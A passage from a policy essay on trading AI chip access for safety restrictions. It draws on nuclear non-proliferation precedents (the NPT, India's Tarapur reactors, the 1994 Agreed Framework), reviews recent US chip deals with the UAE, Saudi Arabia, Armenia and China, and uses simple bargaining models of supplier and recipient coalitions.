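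Efficiency matters more when the supplier wants to prevent a specific danger. Suppose a model that could help someone make a biological weapon takes 100,000 chips to train, and the recipient has 20,000. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a sixth within a year, the recipient could train the model with about 17,000 chips. Withholding further chips would keep the recipient behind the supplier but would no longer prevent the danger.

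*Distillation* is another substitute. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the stronger model's abilities with much less compute than it took to develop them. A supplier that restricts chips but lets anyone use its best models leaves this route open. It can close accounts it suspects of distillation, but it has to spot them among ordinary customers.

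Distillation also creates a loophole in limits on training size. Ansari describes how a developer could train a model above the limit, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller model that complies. To close the loophole, an agreement would have to cover the compute used for unreleased models as well as released ones, or require tests of what the smaller model can do.

Recipients can also start from open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to Ansari, fine-tuning, or adapting an existing model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original. A small state could therefore get a capable model without a frontier training run, and nobody could take the weights back if the state had a dispute with its chip supplier.

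These methods save much more compute in training than in use. A state that gives its hospitals, offices and armed forces access to a model still needs chips to run it, and models often give better answers when they use more compute on each one. A supplier could therefore lose much of its influence over which models a recipient can obtain but still control how widely the recipient can use them.

A good substitute also makes building chips less worthwhile. Suppose open models and efficient algorithms raise the recipient's disagreement payoff from 3 to 6 at no cost, without changing the value of the deal. The recipient then gets 7.5, and spending 1 on factories that raise the disagreement payoff to 7 would increase its share by only 0.5. It therefore doesn't build, and the supplier gets 1.5, compared with 1 if the recipient had its own chips and 3 at the start.

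## The nuclear precedent: civilian technology in return for restraint

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several countries could build the bomb within a decade, and withholding technology was unlikely to stop all of them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, offered such countries help with civilian nuclear energy if they agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

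### What non-nuclear states asked for

Three articles of the treaty set out this exchange. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them. In Article III, they accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, which must avoid hampering their economic or technological development. Article IV covers the civilian technology.

Stafford and Trager write that by the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. The superpowers had not planned to offer civilian nuclear technology, and many of those states objected that the draft treaty let five countries keep their weapons and gave everyone else nothing in return.

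In September 1967, Mexico proposed new wording, which a US State Department telegram reproduces. The table compares that wording with the revised draft under discussion in March 1968 and with the final text, which the International Peace Institute (2010) reprints.

| Version of Article IV | What every party has a right to | What states able to help must do |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican proposal | Exchange of information | They have a "duty" to contribute to civilian nuclear energy, especially in non-nuclear states |
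| Revised draft, March 1968 | Exchange of information | They co-operate in developing civilian nuclear energy |
| Final treaty | Exchange of equipment, materials and information | They "shall also co-operate" in contributing |

*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) shows from declassified records that American and Soviet negotiators reworked Mexico's proposals until both governments could accept them. In March 1968 the American delegate to the disarmament committee in Geneva (ENDC) said that the revised article gave a right to exchange information and provided for co-operation. The treaty gained a right to exchange equipment and materials only in the final round at the United Nations that spring, when the superpowers accepted several amendments to satisfy non-nuclear states.

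Mexico also wanted the nuclear powers to share the benefits of "peaceful nuclear explosions", which engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. The treaty promised this in Article V, but the 1996 ban on nuclear tests made the promise worthless. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, which the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, considers far short of what most non-nuclear states had sought.

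Even the final Article IV leaves suppliers a lot of freedom. It gives no quantities, prices or dates, and it doesn't oblige any state to sell a reactor to a particular buyer. A chip agreement with similar wording would give a recipient few specific commitments to cite if deliveries stopped.

### Was it really a bargain?

The historian Dane Swango (2014) denies that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty traded civilian technology for restraint. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping the states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share technology with some states that never joined. Miller (2015) summarizes Swango's view as being that the superpowers mainly wanted to stop West Germany and India from acquiring nuclear weapons.

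Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of civilian help was essential to winning over the states that had to give something up. They quote Swango's own finding that American allies and non-aligned countries refused to join a discriminatory system unless they received something in return. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Swango's is about why the superpowers wanted a treaty and theirs is about why other states signed it. But Article IV's importance is easy to exaggerate. British negotiators, for example, worried much more about nuclear sharing within NATO and about inspections.

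Swango's point about outsiders matters more for a chip deal. An offer of technology gives a state a reason to sign only if refusing means losing the technology. Suppose a state values civilian technology at 4 and the bomb at 3. Signing leaves it worse off by 3 if suppliers sell to everyone, but better off by 1 if they sell only to signatories.

When states first signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, suppliers were closer to selling civilian nuclear technology to everyone than to reserving it for members. According to the Arms Control Association, President Eisenhower had abandoned strict secrecy in the 1950s largely because the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer civilian help itself. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2020) found that after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and case studies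 of governments' decisions show that the offer persuaded some to join. The treaty therefore worked more like a bargain after 1974 than it had at first.

### Why the superpowers worked together

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty also needed enforcement. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the common view of the treaty as a grand bargain that states joined willingly with the equally common view of it as a cartel in which the nuclear powers forced everyone else to go without nuclear weapons. In the paper's game-theoretic model, the superpowers have to coerce a few states, but they can do so only because most comply voluntarily.

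Suppose limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 20 to each superpower, and stopping one determined state costs 3. If ten states hold out, stopping them all costs 30, so neither superpower would do it alone, but both gain if they split the cost. If 20 states hold out, each superpower's half is 30, which is more than the 20 it would gain, so enforcement collapses. Enforcement also encourages voluntary compliance, because a state is more willing to give up nuclear weapons if it expects someone to stop its neighbours from getting them.

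At first neither superpower wanted to reward other states for nuclear restraint, because each thought that nuclear-armed allies would strengthen its own side. Coe and Vaynman argue that this changed because France and China used nuclear weapons to become more independent of their patrons. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that the Soviet Union's main concern was always Germany, and that the superpowers cooperated because each had become vulnerable to the other's missiles.

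On either account, the two main suppliers had a reason to stop competing. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that without a cartel, more suppliers enter the market and compete for buyers. Washington and Beijing have no comparable understanding about AI chips, so a recipient may be able to refuse American restrictions and buy from Huawei instead, if Huawei has enough chips to spare. Cooperation on nuclear weapons is weakening too. Bell and colleagues (2023) expect the United States to make fewer non-proliferation deals and to "pay more" for them.

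### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Forecasters in the 1960s thought that 20 to 25 states might soon have nuclear weapons, according to Scheinman (2021). Only nine have them today. This does not show that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, because American security guarantees also gave allies less reason to build their own weapons. Help with civilian nuclear technology could even have made proliferation more likely by teaching more countries how to handle nuclear material.

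There is some evidence that civilian nuclear help encouraged weapons programmes. Fuhrmann's *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* argues that this help gives a state scientific knowledge and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make a weapons programme more tempting. Statistical tests supported this and also linked civilian help to getting the bomb. Fuhrmann's later article *Spreading Temptation* (2009) covered more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that no country had started a weapons programme since 1955 without first receiving civilian help. But most countries that received help never started one, and a government already thinking about the bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors.

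The effect of nuclear assistance on proliferation seems to depend on the kind of assistance. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" assistance, meaning weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Ordinary civilian help had no clear effect. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), which examined the IAEA's technical aid projects since 1972, found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. For chips, the closest equivalent to sensitive assistance is probably lithography equipment, which lets a recipient make chips of its own.

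None of these studies measures the whole bargain, in which a state that accepts the technology also accepts inspections and has something to lose. For example, civilian help might raise a state's chance of seeking the bomb from 10% to 15%, and the treaty might then cut that chance by 60%, to 6%. A study of civilian help alone would find that it makes a weapons programme more likely, even though the whole bargain makes one less likely. Fuhrmann's 2009 results fit this pattern, since treaty members were less likely to start weapons programmes.

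States that join the treaty may never have wanted the bomb, however. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each state was to ratify it, and still found less proliferation among members. A memo for the Stanton Foundation objects that this method shows only correlation.

The threat of losing American support also deterred some states. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) found that states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start weapons programmes after Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made sanctions against states seeking the bomb much more likely. Sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way, because the states still willing to start one had little to lose. The study used data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies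 of South Korea and Taiwan.

Drezner found this selection problem in sanctions generally. It suggests that a chip cut-off would be better at deterring a Gulf state than at stopping a Chinese programme already running.

### India's reactors at Tarapur

The laws that made American threats more believable also led the United States to break a promise to India. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. India agreed to use only American fuel in them and to let inspectors check them.

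The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, not from Tarapur. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. India called the test a peaceful explosion, but the United States and Canada thought it had broken its promise to use their help for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, while the United States kept sending fuel to Tarapur.

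The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then required non-nuclear states to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection in order to receive American reactor fuel. The requirement took effect after a grace period of about two years and covered existing contracts too. India refused because it had agreed to inspections at Tarapur but not at all its other facilities.

In 1980 the American nuclear regulator rejected two fuel shipments to India. President Carter overrode the decision, the House of Representatives voted to block the shipments, and the Senate voted by a margin of two to let them go ahead. Two years later, the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

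This was a case of hold-up, because India had built its power station around a single supplier, which then asked for more. Washington had a serious reason for its new demand, as it did for the chip rule of November 2026, but India still had to accept new terms or lose its fuel. The demand failed because India could threaten to reprocess the used American fuel, which contained plutonium, and because France was willing to take over the fuel supply.

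Tarapur also shows a weakness in using legislation to bind a supplier. Although a law can stop a president from breaking a promise, Congress can later pass one that requires it, as it did in this case. A supplier that becomes stricter after one recipient's breach may deter other recipients from cheating but also give them less reason to rely on its contracts.

### The 1994 Agreed Framework

North Korea's nuclear agreement with the United States was meant to address distrust on both sides. By the early 1990s North Korea had a small reactor that could make up to one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. It was building two larger ones, which would have raised the total to about 30 bombs' worth a year. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea would freeze and later dismantle all three. In return, an American-led consortium would build two light-water reactors, which are harder to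 use for weapons, and supply heavy fuel oil in the meantime.

Fossil-fuel power stations would have been cheaper and quicker to build than reactors. *Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence 2020) argues that both sides preferred reactors because they made each side's promises easier to believe. Construction accounts for about 70% of the cost of nuclear power, so the builders would lose a great deal if they abandoned the project. North Korea would need foreign fuel and expertise for decades. It would also have to shut a reactor down to remove the plutonium, and satellites could detect the shutdown.

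The two sides then spread their most costly steps over time:

- North Korea froze its reactors as oil shipments began.
- The consortium would build much of the first reactor, but without its nuclear parts.
- North Korea would then admit inspectors to the sites it had kept closed.
- The nuclear parts would arrive as North Korea began sending its used fuel abroad.
- North Korea would start dismantling its old reactors when the first new one was ready, and finish when the second was.

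The framework never got beyond the early steps. Oil shipments and construction were late because American funding fell short, and North Korea complained that Washington was not committed to the deal. In 2002 the Bush administration accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to the bomb, and had the consortium stop oil shipments and construction. North Korea restarted its small reactor and extracted the plutonium from its used fuel.

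Some analysts conclude that North Korea planned to cheat from the start, and others that both sides broke their word. Lawrence emphasises that North Korea lost more than 98% of its developing plutonium complex, and that its nuclear activities followed the consortium's progress. But the two larger reactors, which accounted for 250 of the programme's 255 megawatts, were unfinished, so most of what North Korea gave up was future capacity. A government unsure of the deal could reasonably have given up those reactors and secretly worked on enrichment as insurance.

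American allies, mainly South Korea and Japan, had spent nearly $2 billion on the first reactor when the deal with North Korea collapsed. North Korea had wanted the United States to pay because it doubted Washington's promise, and Washington would have lost its own money by backing out. Since the allies had paid most of the bill instead, the Bush administration could abandon the project at little cost to itself.

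Ending the whole deal also ended the restriction that was working. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the framework with holding back North Korea's programme for almost a decade. A chip supplier that discovers a secret breach would face a similar choice, because cutting off all supply would free the recipient from the limits it was still observing.

North Korea made a second deal in 2005, when it promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons for what *Marching Toward a U.S.-North Korea Summit* (2018) calls a similar basket of incentives. Those talks stalled over verification in 2008. In Bas and Coe's model, states make such deals either early, when a weapons programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. The late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects one may refuse an early offer. Suppose a deal now is worth 3 to the state and a deal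 in three years would be worth 6. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, the later deal is worth about 4.4 today, so the state will wait unless the losses from continuing its programme exceed 1.4.

### How far chips resemble reactors

The comparison is strongest on suppliers' power to refuse sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. India could turn to France for fuel, but a state that loses access to Nvidia's chips has few alternatives. Sharing either technology can also make both the supplier and the recipient safer. The IAEA teaches countries with new nuclear programmes how to prevent accidents, and a chip supplier could do the same for AI.

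Chips and reactors create dependence in different ways. A light-water reactor can run for more than half a century, but it needs new fuel every year or two, so cutting off the supply soon leaves it idle. Chips that the recipient owns stay useful after a cut-off until they become outdated. Rented computing power is more like reactor fuel, because the supplier can withdraw it.

Military and civilian uses of AI are also harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. To make a bomb from power-reactor fuel, a state has to extract the plutonium, and inspectors can count fuel rods to see whether any are missing. A company can train a medical model and a military one on the same chips without moving anything. A rule that allows civilian AI and bans military AI would therefore need much closer inspection than a nuclear one, which would raise worries about secrecy.

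The recipient may also give up more under an AI restriction than under a nuclear one. Stafford and Trager note that partial progress toward a nuclear weapon has little value, so a state that stops short of one gives up little. Each improvement in AI is useful in itself, so a limit on training also deprives the recipient of better software for its companies and hospitals.

Companies hold most AI technology. In the 1960s the American government owned the country's enrichment plants, so it could promise to supply nuclear fuel itself. Today Washington can stop Nvidia from selling chips, but it can't normally make the company sell to a particular state at an agreed price. A promise to supply chips may therefore need contracts with companies as well as with the government.

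The hardest difference from the nuclear case to deal with is that the most feared AI does not exist yet. When states signed the NPT, they knew what a nuclear bomb could do and which five countries had one. Stafford and Trager treat the nuclear case as a simpler version of their model, in which the leader has already made its breakthrough. But a chip supplier that is still racing for a breakthrough has a reason to keep its best chips for itself, which the nuclear powers did not have with civilian reactors.

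The recipient would have to give up something whose value nobody knows. The two sides may also disagree about how close the recipient is to developing dangerous AI, and so about whether it should get the terms of an early deal or a late one.

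## What states have traded chips for so far

Recipients of American chips have promised much less since 2024 than non-nuclear states did in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States has given buyers in the Gulf and the Caucasus access to advanced chips. In return, the buyers have made promises about investment, diplomacy and Chinese equipment, but almost none about how they develop or use AI.

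### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. American officials had worried about G42's links to China. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. It gained a way to get American chips and models, although Microsoft still needed export licences for the chips.

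The two companies also gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments in a binding agreement. The assurances covered security and responsible AI development, and are the closest any Gulf deal has come to a safety restriction. But the companies did not publish the agreement with their announcement, so it was unclear whether it ruled out anything G42 wanted to do.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. Washington could then press Microsoft to bring a case rather than rely on Emirati courts. However, Microsoft partly owns G42 and would be harmed by a dispute with it. Microsoft would overlook a breach unless it expected the breach, plus any US penalty for ignoring it, to do more harm than the dispute.

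### The Gulf agreements of 2025

President Trump reached much larger agreements with the Emirati and Saudi governments in May 2025. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, compared the reported quantities with the size of frontier data centres. They thought tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk, but more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would put Gulf companies on track to build data centres close to the frontier. More than a million for one company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

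The first phase of the Saudi deal was well below those levels, with 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips for the state-backed company Humain. But the administration was reportedly considering more than a million H100-equivalents for G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for each company, with conditions on security and reporting.

Limiting the number of chips a recipient gets also limits the size of the models it can train. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted such limits mainly to keep frontier development in the United States, so the safety benefit would be a side effect. Their other recommendations also focused on protecting American technology. They wanted companies receiving many chips to cut ties with Chinese investors, follow American cybersecurity guidance, report where the chips were, and stop Chinese customers from using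 the chips to train advanced models.

The White House announced that the Emirates would align their national security regulations more closely with America's and invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates. Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that such pledges often include projects already under way and that trading chips for "illusory investment commitments" would be a mistake.

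They considered the threat to refuse future licences Washington's strongest means of enforcement, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years. A cut-off would take effect gradually. If a recipient's chips last four years and it has bought equal numbers each year, it would lose a quarter of its capacity in the first year and half by the end of the second. That may be enough to punish smuggling, but it would do little to stop a recipient from using its existing chips for one dangerous training run.

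### Licence-free chips for the Emirates

In July 2026 the United States made access for some Emirati buyers much easier. The rule, which appears in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), removes the licence requirement for AI chips going to three groups:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its affiliate Core42
- eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries.

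Everyone else in the Emirates, including state-owned companies, still needs a licence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* says the rule's exceptions are conditional, contrary to press reports that chips and military goods had become licence-free for the whole country. Separate controls on particular uses and users still apply to approved buyers.

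The official reasons for the change were mainly military and commercial. The Commerce Department cited cooperation against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the Emirates' efforts to control exports of sensitive technology. An American export control officer works in the country to help prevent diversion. The rule does not limit the training of models or require that they be tested, and it allows military use by including the armed forces.

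Freifeld (2026), in the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the Emirates became the only country in its new export-control group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the change would end arguments within the administration over licences for companies such as G42. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the favourable treatment of G42 and the investment company MGX, saying that the Emirati royal behind both had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump. Negotiators influenced by private gains may accept terms that are worth less to the United States than the chips.

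The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. Unless the two companies have become American by then, they will have to reapply to keep their status. G42 is therefore exploring the sale of a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips*.

This demand falls on companies, while the Emirati government keeps its own access. A sale would be hard to reverse, because G42's owners could not simply take back control if the United States later changed the rules, which it could do quickly under the 2018 export control law. The United States would therefore gain lasting authority over G42 in return for access that it could still withdraw.

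### Chips for a peace agreement

Armenia and Azerbaijan reached a preliminary peace agreement in Washington in August 2025, after decades of conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that American negotiators had offered Armenia easier access to Nvidia chips to help secure the agreement. The offer covered about 70,000 chips for a data centre built by Firebird, according to *US Promised Armenia Nvidia Chips as Part of Azerbaijan Peace Deal* (Ostiller, 2026). That is more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed many countries over three years.

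A government can trade a chip licence for a concession at little expense. As The Next Web points out, Washington can grant or delay a licence without spending money or passing a law. Suppose the peace terms alone would leave Armenia's government worse off by 1, and the chips are worth 2 to it. With the licence, the government accepts terms it would otherwise refuse, and Nvidia makes a profit on the sale.

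JAMnews' *Armenia is building AI factory with Nvidia chips* lists other benefits that Azerbaijan received: a strategic partnership document, promises of cooperation and the suspension of Section 907, an American law that restricted aid to the country. But the promised route across Armenia to Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan cut off from the rest, has not opened.

Hetq's *Texts of Three MOUs Signed by Armenia and the U.S* includes the memorandum on AI and semiconductors that the two governments signed at the summit. They agreed to work on improving export controls and preventing the diversion of "artificial intelligence resources". Armenia would also work towards a better status under American export rules. The closest thing to a safety term is a plan to prepare workers to use AI, "including issues of freedom, accuracy, integrity, and purpose", which does not restrict what anyone may build.

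The memorandum creates no legal rights or obligations, so neither side could enforce it, and either can discontinue it with 60 days' notice before a yearly renewal. Washington's control over later licences gives it more influence than the memorandum does. The Next Web reports that nobody has published the terms of Firebird's licence or explained what would happen to it if the peace agreement failed. The data centre opened in August 2026, a year after the summit, so Armenia already has much of what it wanted while the peace agreement is still preliminary.

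### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders discussed both chips and AI safety in 2026, but neither government has publicly offered chips in exchange for AI restrictions. Trump and Xi held their first meeting of the year in Beijing in May. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the new dialogue channels uncertain. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) is more positive and credits the meeting with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

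Before his second meeting with Xi, in Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, citing Bloomberg, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But at the summit, Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

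The US and Chinese leaders met for the third time in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington had tightened its controls on rented computing power. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the leaders favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not defined them. On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

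Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so the new pledge covers more decisions.

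This is the clearest AI safety restriction in any of these negotiations, and Washington did not trade chips for it. Each state makes the same promise and is safer if the other keeps it. The promise may also be easy to keep if their commanders already want to make such decisions themselves. But neither government has announced a way to check compliance, and inspecting how a rival's army makes decisions would reveal a great deal about its plans.

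The leaders made no comparable progress on chips. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and Chinese companies had ordered few of them. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the November controls, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials blamed the controls on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as their best hope of preventing more. George Chen, a consultant who spoke to Ng for *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), expected the two sides to concentrate on farm trade first because chips and AI were more contentious.

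### The terms compared

| Deal | Recipient got | United States or its firms got | Means of enforcement | Published AI safety term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Investment and a route to American chips | Removal of Huawei equipment, a cloud customer | Arbitration in London | General assurance of responsible AI |
| UAE, 2025–26 | Licence-free chips for approved buyers | Investment, export controls, military cooperation | Approvals Washington can end | None |
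| Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Chips for Humain | Investment pledges, security and reporting rules | Future licences | None |
| Armenia, 2025–26 | About 70,000 chips | Progress towards peace, work against diversion | Future licences | None |
| H200 sales to China, 2026 | Nvidia's second-tier chips | A 25% tariff, limits on users | Licences | None |
| US–China military pledge, 2026 | The same promise from the other side | The same promise from the other side | None announced | Human involvement in major military operations |

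Every chip deal in the table includes protection against China or against diversion. The American government took a direct share of revenue only from sales to China, while friendly states offered investment or diplomatic help.

Unpublished licences could contain safety terms that are not in the table. But the US government has publicised its security conditions, and it would have little reason to hide a requirement to test models or report accidents.

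### What recipients say about the deals

Emirati and Armenian officials present chip access as a sign of trust. Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, said the July rule recognized his country's export controls (Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*). ARKA's *Armenia becomes US strategic partner in semiconductor industry* reports that Mkhitar Hayrapetyan, Armenia's minister for high-tech industry, said the memorandum was making Armenia a strategic partner in semiconductors. Armenpress, the Armenian state news agency, quotes Melania Harutyunyan as telling the Wall Street Journal that the agreements were "important peace dividends offered to Armenia".

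Some scholars are more doubtful about how much control such deals bring. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu distinguish between having data centres on a state's territory, having domestic companies own them and having domestic suppliers make the chips. The Emirates have data centres on their territory and, through G42, some domestic ownership. If American companies buy control of G42, the Emirates will have more chips on their territory but less control over who runs them.

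China has shown the most concern about depending on foreign chips, and has held back H200 imports to protect its own industry. The UAE has no advanced chip industry to protect, so it has more reason to accept dependence and can count easier access as a success even if the conditions are demanding.

### Why the deals contain so few safety terms

A restriction is usually worth trading only if the supplier gains more from it than the recipient loses. Safety terms could fall short of this because Washington valued them too little, because recipients found them too burdensome, or because poor verification reduced their value. The evidence supports some of these explanations better than others.

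The burden on the recipient is a weak explanation for the Gulf and Armenian deals. G42 is considering giving up majority control to keep its chips, a much larger concession than reporting accidents or letting outsiders test its models. A limit on training size would be a greater burden for the Emirates, where a state-backed institute develops its own models, but Armenia has little frontier research to give up.

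Verification is more of a problem, because inspectors would struggle to check a cap on training and a company could hide an accident. But the United States demanded protection against chip diversion even though that is also hard to detect. It could have required recipients to submit models for testing before release, since a failure to submit one would be easy to notice.

The most likely explanation for these deals is that Washington did not value safety terms highly. The July rule gives detailed reasons for trusting the Emirates with chips, but those reasons concern Iran, investment and diversion. American officials may also assume that American companies will run the data centres responsibly. But relying on those companies amounts to a safety restriction only if Washington regulates them, and Trump has said he opposes strong regulation.

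Washington treats withholding chips from China as a safety measure in itself. Bessent argued that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On that view, selling better chips in return for AI limits would trade a protection Washington already has for one it would struggle to verify. Offering the H200 would also not secure much restraint, because Beijing is already turning it down. Washington would have to offer a more advanced chip, which Trump has so far refused to do.

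## Supplier clubs and the agreements now proposed

A recipient can turn down a restriction if another supplier will sell it chips without one. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each hold a necessary part of the chip supply chain, and China makes AI chips that it could export. The restrictions any one of them can ask for depend on what the others do.

### When one supplier undercuts another

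Suppose two states sell interchangeable chips to the same recipient. As before, the chips are worth 10 to the recipient and cost 2 to supply, and the restriction costs the recipient 4. Both suppliers charge 5, so the sale earns a profit of 3. The restriction also reduces a danger to both suppliers, and each values that reduction at 1 no matter who makes the sale. If both insist on the restriction, or both drop it, they share the sale equally. If only one insists, the recipient buys from the other.

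| | Second supplier insists | Second supplier drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First supplier insists | 2.5 each | First gets 0, second gets 3 |
| First supplier drops it | First gets 3, second gets 0 | 1.5 each |

Each supplier does better by dropping the restriction whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 1.5 instead of 2.5. This happens whenever the restriction is worth less to each supplier than half the profit, which is 1.5 here. With five interchangeable suppliers, each gets only a fifth of the sale if all insist on the restriction, so it has to be worth at least 2.4 to each for them to keep insisting. Even then, a supplier that expects the others to drop the restriction will drop it too, because insisting alone gets it nothing.

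Suppliers that expect to make many sales have more reason to keep insisting on a restriction. If undercutting once leads both suppliers to drop the restriction for good, the undercutter gains 0.5 on the first sale and loses 1 on every later one. Any supplier with a discount factor of at least one third will therefore keep insisting. This depends on each supplier noticing when the other undercuts, but a government can waive a condition in an unpublished licence.

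A supplier club of the United States and China works only if both want the restriction. A ban on passing chips to China does not benefit Beijing, so China would undercut it no matter how many future sales were at stake. A rule against AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons also protects China, so Beijing might stick to it. A club that includes China is therefore more plausible for safety restrictions than for the protections against diversion that Washington has mostly sought.

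### States that can only block

The Netherlands cannot undercut anyone in this way, because a lithography machine is useless to a Gulf state that wants to run models. The exception is a sale to China, which could use the machines to make chips and then undercut every other supplier. Chen and Tozzi (2026) urge Washington to rally its partners to keep this equipment from China in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The Netherlands can also block a deal, since nobody makes leading chips without ASML's machines.

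States that can each block a deal have to share its value. If a deal is worth 9 and nobody has a fallback, a recipient and a single supplier get 4.5 each under the Nash bargaining solution. If five suppliers must all consent, each of the six parties gets 1.5. The deal may also fail if the suppliers don't consult each other, because five suppliers that each ask for 2 are asking for 10 in total, which is more than the deal is worth.

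Washington avoids much of this problem because it can stop a Taiwanese shipment without Taiwan's agreement, though it can't promise one.

### Recipients that bargain together

Recipients can gain from forming a bloc when chips are scarce. Suppose two recipients want the same batch of chips, a deal with either is worth 9, and nobody has a fallback. The supplier can make them bid against each other until the winner gets almost nothing. If they negotiate as a bloc and share the chips, the bloc gets 4.5, or 2.25 for each member. But if the supplier has enough chips to make a separate deal worth 9 with each, each recipient would get 4.5 on its own, and they would gain nothing by forming a bloc.

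Such a bloc is easy to split. The supplier could offer one member 3 to sign alone and keep 6 for itself.

A shared fallback is harder to undo. In the original example, a recipient whose disagreement payoff rose from 3 to 7 gained 2 in the negotiations. If that rise required a computing centre that cost 6, no state would build one alone, but four states that could all rely on the same centre would gain 8 in total, so it would be worth building together.

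*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that European and other "bridge powers" outside the United States and China pool their compute. It finds that these countries could probably produce frontier models in the next few years with the compute they have, plan or could obtain, though keeping up would take much more investment. They also have researchers, as 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But a project built with American chips would become a weaker fallback if the United States refused to replace them.

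### Pax Silica and Chinese exports

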